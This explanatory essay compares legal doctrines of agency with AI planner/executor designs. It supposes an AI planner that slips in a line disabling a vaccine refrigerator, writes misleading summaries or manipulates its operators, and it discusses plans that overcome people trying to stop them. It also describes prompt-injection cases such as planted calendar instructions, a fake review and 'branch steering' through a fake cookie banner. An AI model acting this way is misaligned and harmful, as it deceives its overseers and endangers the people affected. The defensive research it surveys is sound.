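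The result would have been different if Stephens had known that the bottle contained poison and had given it to George anyway. She would have been the principal and Michael an accessory, even if Michael had specified the dose to the drop. So the doctrine depends on what the executor knows, and the plan's granularity has no direct bearing on it. (Being an accessory is not a light matter. English courts can punish an accessory as severely as a principal.)

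### Free, deliberate and informed

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* gives the corresponding rule for people who do know what they are doing. If one person creates a situation and a second person, not acting together with the first, makes a "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention to exploit it, the law normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility for the result. Lawyers say the intervention breaks the chain of causation.

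The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, relied on this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The judges had to decide when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if someone freely takes a drug and dies of it. They answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." They recognised exceptions for people who are young or vulnerable, or who act because of duress, deception or mistake.

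The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. Loading a program into an interpreter is like putting the kettle on, whereas handing it to a manager who can read it and decline is more like giving advice.

Courts have recently had to decide how much a person must know for a decision to be informed. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, died in October 2015 after drinking whisky and taking Dalmane, a sedative. The prosecution alleged that Benjamin Field, who had pretended to love him and stood to inherit under his will, killed him by giving him whisky or Dalmane or by smothering him. In 2019 a jury convicted Field of murder. The judge had told the jurors they could treat giving Farquhar the whisky as a cause of his death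 even if he agreed to drink it, unless he knew Field meant it to kill him.

The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to help in an emergency. In its view, Field's secret intention had similarly changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing. A later panel of the court disagreed in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). The swimmer relies on a promise of rescue, but no evidence showed that Farquhar thought he was in danger or drank because he expected Field to look after him. He knew he was drinking whisky, and often drank it. If the prosecution had proved that Field secretly gave him the Dalmane, Farquhar's decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the hidden sedative made the whisky much more dangerous. But the judge had not asked the jury to decide whether Field secretly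 gave it to him.

The panel quashed the conviction and the prosecution appealed. In December 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal, as Scottish Legal News reports in *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. The court held that *Kennedy* remains good law and that a decision to drink or take a drug does not become uninformed merely because the supplier secretly wants it to be fatal. Field faces a retrial.

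### Who spoiled the vaccine

Suppose the machine running version C also controls the clinic's refrigerator, and somebody has added a line to its program to turn off the cooling for one weekend in February. The vaccine, which belongs to the district health office, spoils. The offence considered here is destroying the vaccine on purpose, though the law also punishes some reckless damage.

Innocent agency points straight past the interpreter, which is only a thing. It would point past an assistant too, even one who used a lot of judgement in following version B, if somebody had convinced the assistant that the switch worked a lamp. It doesn't settle who is responsible between the planner, who wrote the line, and the manager, who started the program. That depends on what each of them knew and wanted:

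- The planner wanted to ruin the vaccine, and the manager didn't know about the line. The planner is the principal and the manager is an innocent agent.
- The manager understood the line and ran the program in order to ruin the vaccine. The manager is the principal, and the planner is at most an accessory if the two were not working together.
- The manager asked for the line and told the planner that it would defrost an empty refrigerator. The manager is the principal, and the planner is an innocent agent.
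- The planner was a student who put the line into coursework to see whether the teacher was reading carefully, and the manager found the program online and missed it. Nobody destroyed the vaccine on purpose, so there is no principal.

The program's text and the interpreter's actions are the same in all four cases, so a plan that leaves its executor no discretion doesn't make its author the principal. In the third case, the planner wrote every step and is in the same position as the child who found the bottle. The manager wrote none of it, but chose to start the program for the sake of the result, so the person who starts a plan is as serious a candidate for the real actor as the person who writes it.

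The ruling in Field's case suggests that if a planner hoped the program would ruin the clinic but had honestly explained every line, the manager's decision to run it would still be informed. A hidden line that switches off the refrigerator is more like a hidden sedative. The case of a manager who has the whole program but cannot follow it is less clear, because Farquhar knew what whisky was and what it did, while somebody who starts ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code may know only what its author promised.

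If the line was an honest mistake, the dispute would move to the civil courts, where the district could sue for negligence. The Supreme Court of Canada discussed this kind of case in October 2026 in *Hemmings v Padmore*. Plaxton (2026), in *The dustbin of history?*, quotes three of its judges, who separate factual causation from remoteness, the question of whether the connection between a wrong and an injury is close enough to make someone liable. They regard only factual causation as a strictly causal question. The planner's line and the manager's decision both pass that test, because the vaccine would have survived if either had been absent. Choosing between them would take a value judgement about who should bear the loss. In the earlier House of Lords case *Kennedy*, Lord Bingham similarly warned against applying causation mechanically without regard to why the question arises. A court's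 answer is therefore partly a decision about whom to hold responsible.

### Intent in an AI planner

If the manager asks an AI planner for a way to ruin the vaccine and runs the result, the manager is the principal, and the AI is an instrument just as the interpreter is. These rules are harder to apply when the AI adds the harmful line and no person wanted it. Under the doctrine, the principal must be someone who intended the damage, which excludes the interpreter, because it is a thing, and the manager, who didn't know. The AI chose the line, but a court could not convict it because it is not a legal person. Its developers may never have heard of the clinic, and although they might be liable for negligence, they did not intend to destroy any vaccine.

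Even if the law allowed an AI to be an offender, a prosecutor would have to show that it had something like intent. The judge at Field's trial told the jury that it could infer intention from what a person did and said before, during and after the event. Causal tests of agency could provide similar evidence about a planner by showing whether it would have left out the line about the refrigerator if turning it off did no damage.

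How the planner chooses its plan would also matter. A planner that chooses a plan for the effects of issuing it, and writes a misleading summary so that the manager will accept it, resembles Catherine Michael, who called the laudanum medicine so that the nurse would use it. A planner that chooses a plan because it would succeed if executed is closer to the student with the coursework, who doesn't consider whether anyone will run the program. A court would hesitate to say that such a student intended to spoil a real clinic's vaccine, even if the program was bound to spoil any vaccine in a refrigerator it controlled.

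Side effects are harder still. Suppose the clinic asks an AI to cut its electricity bill, and the AI writes the line because refrigerators use a lot of power. It predicts that the vaccine will get warm, but its score depends only on the bill. An English jury may find that a person intended a result if the person realised it was virtually certain, even if they did not want it. A court would have to decide whether a planner with a predicted temperature in its memory has realised anything. *R v Michael* does not help here, because nobody doubted that Catherine Michael understood what the laudanum would do.

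## AI systems that write a full program before acting

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a program like version C in seconds. In many existing systems, such a model writes a plan and something else carries it out. These systems differ in how much the executor decides, so comparing their results gives some idea of what changes as plans become more detailed.

Most AI agents choose one action at a time instead of committing to a plan. In this loop, called ReAct, a model looks at the current situation, acts, and uses the result to choose its next action. An agent ordering vaccine this way would read the supplier's web page before every click. It could adapt to whatever it found there, but anyone able to put text on the page could also try to give it instructions. A customer review might claim that the clinic has authorised an order for 4,000 doses, and the model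 would read this while deciding what to do next. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

### Deciding before reading

One defence against prompt injection is for the model to choose its actions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the plan-then-execute pattern. In the paper's example, a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing John Doe, before it sees the calendar. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email, because the model writes that after reading the entry.

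CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2025, replaces the list of actions with a program. It uses two models. The planner sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes the whole program in advance. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading text from outside, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. For the same request, the program might be:

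```
0. read today's calendar and call the result x
1. have the second model format x, and call the answer x
2. email x to john.doe@company.com
```

Suppose a calendar entry contains an order to forward the user's private emails to a stranger. The interpreter fetches the entry at line 0 and passes it to the second model at line 1. The order may cause that model to return nonsense instead of a schedule, but the model can't open or send any emails. The interpreter then sends the nonsense at line 2 to John Doe, whose address the planner wrote into the program before anything read the calendar.

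The interpreter has no discretion in this example, but the second model chooses the words of the email. How much its choices matter depends on what the program does with its answers. If the program relied on the second model to find John Doe's address in the calendar, that model would be choosing the recipient, and its mistake could spoil a faultless plan, as the clinic's scanner could. The second model's answer can also determine which branch the interpreter takes. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that has a model judge whether some changes to a codebase are valid and approves them if the model answers yes. A planted comment could trick the model into answering yes, though it could not make the program do anything that isn't already written in it. CaMeL's interpreter therefore also restricts access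 to data.

### Programs that hardly ever consult a model

Piet and colleagues sorted 860 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents, and judged that a program could complete 81% of them without calling a model while it ran. The other 19% needed a model only to interpret text, for example to find dissatisfied customers among reviews. No task resembled "read my emails and do whatever they ask", which nobody could turn into a program without seeing the emails.

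These are judgements about the tasks, not results from running agents. They assume that every website offers programmers a complete and well-documented set of operations, but few do. WebArena's discussion forum, for example, provides the operations needed for only a third of its tasks.

Many of the same researchers then built an agent called Baya and supplied the missing operations by hand. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe Baya's planner, which receives the request, a catalogue of operations and some notes on each website, but has no access to the live site. The planner writes a Python program and tests it on invented responses, and a separate process then runs the program.

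Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on average across three models. A ReAct agent with the same operations and notes, plus a browser, completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. In a separate test with 84 planted attacks, none diverted Baya. The attacks influenced the behaviour of the two ReAct agents in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases, although they rarely achieved the attacker's final aim. Baya's main drawback was its speed. It took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the better ReAct agent.

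Only 13 of the 627 programs that Chow and colleagues examined contained a call to a model, and 11 of them made the call when run. That is about 2%, whereas Piet and colleagues had expected about 16% of the tasks on these four websites to need one. Part of the reason may be that Baya's instructions favour fixed rules, and one program in six used a routine for matching similar pieces of text. Such rules can work less well than reading the text. For example, a program that looks for the word "small" will miss reviewers who complain in other words that a pair of headphones doesn't fit over their ears. In such cases, the planner removes the executor's discretion by making a cruder choice in advance.

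More detail can also create more opportunities for error. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the better ReAct agent beat Baya on both shopping sites, by 89.3% to 78.7% on one. Someone using a browser can repeat an old order by pressing "Reorder", but Baya's program had to look up the customer's orders, work out which item the user meant, create a cart, add the item, fill in the addresses and submit the order. The operations available to Baya required this much detail.

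The language of the plan matters too. In an earlier version of Baya, the planner wrote a structured list of operations, with their inputs, order and conditions, for a fixed engine to follow. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this version averaged 66.9% across the four sites, compared with 82.4% for the version that writes Python. Python made it easier to rank and filter results, which many of the shopping tasks required. But *SPA* (2026) describes a restricted language that excludes arbitrary computation so that a checker can judge a plan's safety without running it.

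*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) restricts the planner further. The model chooses from a fixed set of building blocks for processing data and fills in their settings. Seven automatic checks either reject the plan or pass it on to become a program, and no model takes part after that. The plans have no branches, and nobody may repair one that fails. On 50 tasks designed to cause confusion about the structure of the data, this system succeeded on 44, while GPT-4.1 succeeded on 20 and Claude Sonnet on 26 when writing code freely. Some of the system's failures occurred because the planner used a block that accepts any database query instead of the stricter block meant for the calculation, and the results lacked a required column.

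### Planning for an unseen screen

An agent that works through an ordinary screen clicks at coordinates instead of calling named operations, and the same click may log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless adapts CaMeL to this kind of work. The planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that repeatedly has a second model describe the screen, checks the description for something the planner expected, such as a cookie banner, and takes the matching branch.

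As a result, the programs are much longer, averaging 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs in an office setting with named tools. In a typical run, about half of the program's steps are fallbacks that the interpreter never uses. Even so, the system reached at most 57% of the performance of leading models that look at the screen before every action.

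The second model also has more influence here than in the calendar example, because it chooses where to click and its descriptions determine which branch the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues exploited this with a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program already contained an instruction to close cookie banners, so the interpreter clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. In this attack, which they call *branch steering*, the attacker adds nothing to the plan but gets the interpreter to follow a branch the planner wrote for another purpose.

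*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a later system, COBRA, which can merge five candidate plans into one branching program. COBRA completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for Foerster and colleagues' system. COBRA worked best with a strong model as planner and a smaller one reading the screen. Small models often wrote invalid plans when used as planners.

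### An executor with orders to follow the plan

In all these systems, ordinary software ensures that the steps happen as written. A language model that carries out the plan instead may not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act in a ReAct loop with the plan in view. The share of runs that completed the planned steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the type of task. The models followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, one model followed 36.5% of its plans with four or five steps but only 1.2% of those with eight to ten.

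Software that enforced the plan's structure raised success on the household tasks from 48% to 92%. Some of this gain may not come from following the plan more closely, because the kind of plan that did best on these tasks involves trying several candidates and keeping the best result.

*PLAN-AND-PATCH* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the plan's contribution from the executor's. The researchers trained two small models as planners for household tasks and for crafting items from recipes in text-based simulations. The planner receives the goal, the starting situation and the available actions. For each step, it writes an action, the objects involved and the expected result. The executor, another language model, outputs one action at a time and must follow the planned actions in order.

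Kumar and colleagues gave the same stored plans from two planners to a small executor, Qwen3-8B, and a much stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5. On the household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded with 44.0% of one planner's plans and 45.5% of the other's, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded with 96.3% and 94.8%. On the crafting tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded with 63% and 66%, and Claude Sonnet 5 with 94% of each planner's plans.

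If the plans had left nothing for the executor to work out, any executor able to carry out the steps would have done equally well. So either the small model failed to follow clear instructions or the strong one supplied something the plans lacked. There is some evidence for the first explanation. Kumar and colleagues could identify the failed step in 106 of the small executor's unsuccessful household runs, and in 103 of them that step matched one in a reference plan based on an expert's demonstration. Most of these steps were instructions to pick something up. But a correct step can also fail because an earlier one sent the executor to the wrong place.

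The second explanation is possible because the executor sees the goal and current situation as well as the plan, so a strong model could notice a bad step and work around it despite its instructions. Kumar and colleagues did not test Sonnet 5 without a plan, so some of its success may have had little to do with the planner. Without a plan, Qwen3-8B completed 38.1% of the household tasks and 48% of the crafting tasks, so the plans helped it somewhat, but replacing it with Sonnet 5 helped far more.

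Repairing the plans had a smaller effect. After a failure, the small executor picks out the steps that seem to be at fault and explains why. The planner rewrites only those steps, and the executor starts again from the beginning. One round of repair fixed 17.1% of failed plans with one planner and 21.1% with the other. When a judge with a reference plan picked out the faulty steps instead, the figures rose to 29.1% and 29.7%, so part of the difficulty is finding the mistake.

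Kumar and colleagues report that repairs raised overall success on the household tasks to about 60%. They attribute this to repairs based on the executor's own diagnosis, but their figures produce that total only if the repairs used the judge's diagnosis. With the executor's diagnosis, success would be about 52% for one planner and 55% for the other.

### An executor that chooses the means

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of the steps but leaves open how to do each one. Its plans are in ordinary English with a few keywords, such as IF, GOTO and FORALL. At each step, models choose whether to use an existing tool, write and run Python, or have a language model answer directly. A model also decides whether the condition in an IF step holds. The system checks each result against constraints derived from the task and tries again if the result fails. After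 a set number of failures, a model completes the step without further checks, so the executor has the most freedom on steps that have repeatedly failed.

The planner and the executor both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o alone gave the expected answer to 58.3% of the problems. When it had to follow a plan, this fell to 46.9%. With the same plans, RunAgent reached 81.1%, or 75.4% without the constraint checks. Srivastava and colleagues think a plan can distract a model from solving the problem without making it take the steps one by one. RunAgent also writes code and gets several attempts at each step, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from keeping to the plan's order.

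Plan-and-Act leaves the executor even more to decide. In an example from *PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a user wants to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The planner writes two steps: going to the "Contributors" section, then identifying and following the top contributor. The executor reads the web page's code and chooses what to click or type.

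Erdogan and colleagues tested several planners with a trained and an untrained executor on 165 web tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each combination completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 23.63 |
| Trained, one plan at the start | 29.63 | 43.63 |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24 | 53.94 |

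A bad planner can be worse than none. The trained executor did worse with the untrained planner's advice than on its own, probably because the planner didn't know the websites. A good planner tripled the untrained executor's success. (Letting both models reason in writing before answering raised the best result to 57.58%. These are models from 2024 and early 2025, and Baya completed 81.9% of a larger set of similar tasks with a newer one.)

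### What replanning changes

Replanning after every action helped both executors in Plan-and-Act, the untrained one by 14.6 percentage points and the trained one by 10.3. In the GitHub example, the first plan can't name the top contributor because the executor hasn't opened the list yet. Once it has, the next plan can include the name, and the executor only has to find the right button. Replanning may help because it moves this choice from the executor to the planner, which can use the results of earlier actions, as closed-loop control does.

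Replanning also exposes the planner to the web page, including anything an attacker has put there. But Plan-and-Act would not be safe without replanning either, because, as Piet and colleagues point out, planted text can still influence a model that reads the live page to decide how to carry out a fixed plan.

Baya replans in a more limited way. Its planner writes a new program only if the old one fails, at most three times, and sees only the old program and an error message. Suppose the program adds a shirt to a wish list without giving a quantity, because the documentation calls the quantity optional, and the website rejects the request. The planner can learn from the error that it must give a quantity. The message is not allowed to include reviews, product descriptions or any other content from the site, so an attacker has no obvious way to reach the planner through it. But the planner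 won't learn of a problem that causes no error, such as a program that puts the wrong shirt on the list.

### Programs that hand decisions back

Some developers turn an agent's repeated work into fixed programs. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes extracting these programs from records of an agent's past runs. A task uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) when an agent carries it out within set limits, 1,000 to 5,000 when a model only interprets or classifies at certain steps, and none when the program is completely fixed. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) has a model write such programs from successful runs and revise them after failures. It reports that well-designed fixed workflows are often faster and more accurate than ReAct loops.

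Other programs return some of the decisions to a model. In the approach of *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a program can ask a model which stage should come next. For an open-ended task, such as looking for security flaws, it can run a loop in which the model chooses every action and the program only limits the number of steps. Taken far enough, this defeats the purpose of writing the program first. Piet and colleagues note that a program free to carry out whatever a model returns can recreate the ReAct loop. It needs only four lines:

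```
0. ask a model for the next action
1. carry it out and show the model the result
2. if "the task is finished" is false, go to line 0
3. end
```

A planner could write this program without seeing any outside data, and an interpreter could run it without using judgement. But the program leaves every decision about the task to the model at line 0, where planted text can reach it. Version D also leaves the schedule to be worked out later, but its author fixed the test for choosing one. CaMeL and Baya avoid the problem because their interpreters treat a model's answer as data and never carry it out as an instruction.

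### Competence, vulnerability and goals

Changing one part of a system while keeping the other the same shows which part most needs to be capable. In Plan-and-Patch, a better executor accounted for most of the difference in performance. In COBRA, the planner needed the stronger model, and a smaller one was enough to read the screen. Attacks show where a system is vulnerable. Planted text can redirect a ReAct agent by influencing the model that chooses its actions, whereas in CaMeL and its successors it can only distort the values that a second model returns.

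None of these experiments tests which part has a goal. Claude Sonnet 5 may succeed more often than Qwen3-8B because it cares more about the result, in whatever sense a model can, or only because it follows instructions with fewer mistakes. Telling these apart would require changing what the actions do, as in the causal test, and seeing which part adapts. For example, a researcher could alter a shopping site so that the add-to-cart operation empties the cart without reporting an error. A Baya program that never checked the cart would make the same call and report success. In Plan-and-Act, the planner would see the empty cart before writing its next plan, and the executor would see it before its next click. If both then looked for another way to fill the cart, both would count as pursuing the user's goal.

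## The planning-only safety argument at both extremes

In CaMeL and Baya, an interpreter runs the planner's program as soon as the planner finishes it. The planning-only safety argument is instead about plans that stay on a screen until somebody decides to use them.

### From maps to open agencies

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the idea to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about it in a discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2012 Karnofsky made it one of his objections to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of powerful AI. His example, recorded in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but he denied that it has any "utility" it seeks to maximise. It shows a route, which the driver can take or ignore. LessWrong's *Tool AI*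 describes the hope as gaining some of the benefits of advanced intelligence without the dangers of letting it act autonomously.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that this was harder than it sounded. In Karnofsky's sketch, the tool predicted the outcome of every possible action. No program could do that in the real world, so the tool would need a shortcut for finding good actions. Its suggestions would then depend on which answers the shortcut made easy to find as well as on what the user wanted. The tool's report can also do harm. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that the disease will certainly kill them soon. That would get rid of the disease at no cost, so the tool tells them this.

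Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but had not got far in saying it precisely. He did not conclude that routing plans through people achieves nothing.

Drexler gave the argument a stronger form in 2019 by describing how a very capable planner could work. In his example, one part of the system turns a conversation with a client into a technical specification for a design, and another generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. No part has the job of making the world turn out a certain way. Anything a part did beyond its job would waste time and computing power, so developers who select for efficiency would tend to remove it. Drexler would also have such systems choose advice by how well it would work if carried out, which gives them no reason to manipulate the client.

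Competition might still push people to hand over decisions to AI. Drexler expects this in missile guidance and financial trading, where a slow decision can mean a loss. He thinks strategy is different, because leaders usually have time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even in a hurry, a leader could scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct. The chosen strategy could provide for fast responses to events and allow great flexibility in an emergency.

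However, speed and flexibility both reduce the leader's control. A strategy that provides for a fast response is a conditional plan, and the leader who approved it makes no further decision when the condition occurs. A strategy that allows flexibility gives its executor discretion when the most is at stake. Drexler points out that people can keep revising a strategy as circumstances change, but this helps only if they can revise it faster than the trouble develops.

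In 2023 Drexler extended the idea into the *open agency model*, with large language models in mind. Some models propose plans, and others criticise and compare them to help with the choice. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Most proposals are never used. At the clinic, three models might each write an ordering program, and a fourth might test them on last winter's figures. The manager would choose one program, and the ordering machine would run it for a month with a spending limit.

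Drexler intends the model for long projects that require many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He does not object to a single agent driving a car. He stresses that the model divides roles, not abilities, so a highly capable AI could fill any role, including executor.

### The dilemma in six steps

Versions A and C of the clinic's plan suggested that this separation might fail at both ends of the scale of detail. In full, the objection is:

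1. A plan leaves its executor either a great deal to work out or nothing.
2. If it leaves a great deal, the executor must search for actions that will achieve the goal.
3. An executor that can do this for a hard goal is an agent, with an agent's dangers.
4. If the plan leaves nothing, the executor needs only a signal to start.
5. The planner's choices then reach the world unaltered, just as if the planner had acted.
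6. So separating the planner from the executor does not make the system any safer.

Step 2 is nearly always true. The exception is a machine with a built-in routine for "Keep us supplied", whose builder did the searching beforehand.

Step 3 is much weaker, because the executor may be a person. An assistant who receives version A has to work out how to keep the clinic in stock, and nobody regards this as a new danger. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that AI systems with fairly narrow abilities might achieve much more if people filled in the gaps for them. He also wondered about training an AI to output only a short, high-level description of its plan.

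Yudkowsky replied that he could build a very safe planner of that kind himself, with a single command that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" That plan is useless because it leaves all the difficulty to the person carrying it out. He then asked why, if a short plan would save the world, nobody had followed it already. If the plan was hard to find, he argued, the AI that found it must have understood many complicated things about the world, and would be very dangerous if it was steering towards the wrong outcome.

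He is right that a plan's length is a poor guide to the work behind it. "Reorder at 300" is short but may take a long calculation to find. But a short plan does restrict the planner. Suppose the planner may only name one of eight suppliers for the manager to telephone. Its answer carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, too few to include a line that turns off the refrigerator. The planner could still pick the one supplier whose vaccine is contaminated, so the restriction works only if none of the eight answers would be a disaster.

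Step 4 is true of any machine that works properly, since a fully specified plan leaves no choices open. In step 5, it is true that the choices arrive unaltered, but "just as if the planner had acted" is too strong. Somebody may decide not to start the plan, and a planner that has finished writing can't respond to what happens afterwards. If the manager unplugs the ordering machine in January, version C does nothing about it, whereas an agent in charge of the orders might look for another way to send them.

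This difference shrinks as the goal gets harder. Few problems have a six-line solution like version C, and a table covering everything that might happen while a company built a factory would be impossibly large. To leave nothing open, a planner would usually have to include an instruction to search, as version D does. But a program that can search well enough to get a factory built is itself an agent. The interpreter running it would have no discretion, and the planner would have created an agent by writing the plan. So replacing a vague plan with a complete one may move the agent from the executor into the plan.

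*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, makes a similar prediction about an AI that only lists plans. If someone asks it how to cure cancer, Wentworth expects most of the plans that would work to involve acquiring resources and choosing actions for their results. He also expects most of them to conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to fit them by chance. On this view, the difficulty comes from searching for a good plan, whether or not the AI can act.

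Even if all the earlier steps were true, they would show only that separation is not enough to make a system safe. Step 6 is the much stronger claim that separation makes no difference. A human executor, a start signal that somebody can withhold, and a planner that can't react once it has finished the plan all make some difference.

### Plans of medium detail

Step 1 leaves out plans between the extremes, which include most real plans. For example, if an AI agent follows Version B, the page of steps for an assistant, the clinic is exposed to both kinds of trouble, because the planner may have written a bad step and the executor may misjudge what counts as a "serious" shortage.

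But an executor with judgement can also catch the planner's mistakes. An interpreter will follow a line telling it to turn off the refrigerator for the weekend, while an assistant will probably ask why. This gives less protection if the executor tends to make the same mistakes as the planner, as two copies of one model might well do. That is a good reason for the diversity among proposers, critics and executors in Drexler's open agencies.

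A plan can also be exact about some things and open about others. CaMeL's program in the calendar example fixed who would receive the email and left its wording to a second model. The clinic could fix the supplier and the largest order allowed, and let an assistant choose the quantities. An executor with these limits needs less ability and can do less damage than one given version A. The manager should set the limits, though, because a planner that might write a harmful plan might also write limits that allow it.

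Another kind of medium plan is exact but short-lived. The planner writes a complete program for four weeks, and the manager looks at the results before asking for the next one. Over a twenty-week winter, the manager makes five decisions instead of one, and a bad ordering rule can run for only four weeks before somebody reviews it. This helps with mistakes that do their damage slowly, but not with the line about the refrigerator, which can spoil the whole stock in one weekend.

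Giving a plan in instalments has a less obvious drawback, which a commenter on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* illustrates with someone asking an oracle for a plan to beat a chess grandmaster. A plan with a reply to every possible move would be far too large, so the natural answer is to advance a pawn, look at the board and ask for another plan. But if the oracle is searching for the plan most likely to work, it might instead tell the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, and then ask for another plan. The grandmaster concludes that his opponent knows about an affair and tries to lose as gracefully as possible, while the player has no idea why the question worked.

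The oracle in this example sees the result of each instalment before it writes the next. Replanning gives the manager more chances to decide, but it also gives the planner more observations, which makes it more like an agent than the logistics student who posted version C online and forgot about it. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, wrote in his notes that an AI and a group of people who keep replanning together also count as a plan in the sense that worried Yudkowsky. If the arrangement works, it keeps correcting its course towards some target, and involving people in the replanning doesn't guarantee that the target is theirs.

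### Whether the danger travels with the plan

Early in that conversation, Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems might be less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." If a powerful AI with bad aims can produce an output that starts a dangerous chain of events, it doesn't matter whether its programmers describe its work as intellectual.

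Ngo later asked about an AI that doesn't carry out its plans and "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how it would select those plans. He gave the example of a superintelligent AI that designs tiny machines by specifying DNA sequences. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending a sequence straight to a laboratory and a person reading the sequence off a screen and retyping it into an email.

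Ngo then described a planner that outputs plans for achieving goals in hypothetical situations. It has to reason about how to achieve goals, but Ngo distinguished it from an agent trying to achieve a goal in its own situation. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea made sense and that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that ordinary training would produce one. He also said that if someone gave it a description of the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous system Ngo hoped to avoid, without any change inside it.

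Soares expected some readers to object that this planner would still only be describing plans, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the frightening kind of system. (A shell command is an instruction typed to a computer's operating system, which can pass one program's output straight to another.)

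That is true of version C, which a single command could send to the ordering machine, but not of version A, which would need an executor that could work out how to keep a clinic supplied. Yudkowsky's remark therefore applies to the detailed extreme, or to a world where capable executors are easy to find. Language models that use tools have brought that world closer, since people can now give a vague plan to an AI agent almost as easily as run a program.

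Finally, Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never completed the thought.

In his notes, Soares summed up one of Yudkowsky's points as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their results, not the ethical theory. Soares imagined a plan for founding a company that would make almost anyone who followed it rich. To succeed so reliably, the plan would need ways of dealing with whatever competitors did, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting their psychological weaknesses. It would be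 frightening no matter who or what wrote it. It might also include ways of overcoming people who tried to stop it, unless its author had made an exception for them.

This plan is frightening because it responds to circumstances, but a plan, like a landmine, can be dangerous without being an agent. Its responsiveness doesn't show that it has a goal in the sense of the causal test, since it might go on exploiting competitors' weaknesses after that had stopped making anyone rich.

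A thought experiment from 2023 removes the planner. Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to come up. They know only that the plan would succeed at something far beyond human ability, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain, and they press a button to execute it. People who take this as a warning about AI expect the plan to kill everybody, because plans for almost any ambitious goal are more likely to succeed if they include gathering resources and eliminating possible threats, and very few would spare people. On this view, the danger comes from the task and not from anything peculiar to agents.

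Only a fully specified plan can run at the press of a button, so this example also belongs to the detailed extreme. It assumes, too, that the share of dangerous plans among all successful ones tells us something about the plan an AI would choose. Critics of the argument pointed out in January 2026 that this depends on how the AI selects plans. Suppose a share *p* of the successful plans is dangerous, and a planner is *k* times as likely to choose any particular safe plan as any particular dangerous one. The chance that it chooses a dangerous plan is

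*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

If 99% of successful plans are dangerous and the planner has no preference between safe and dangerous ones (*k* = 1), the chance that it chooses a dangerous plan is 99%. If it is 100 times as likely to choose any given safe plan as any given dangerous one (*k* = 100), the chance falls to about 50%, and if *k* is 10,000, to about 1%. Drawing plans at random is itself a way of selecting them, and there is no reason to assume an AI would do it.

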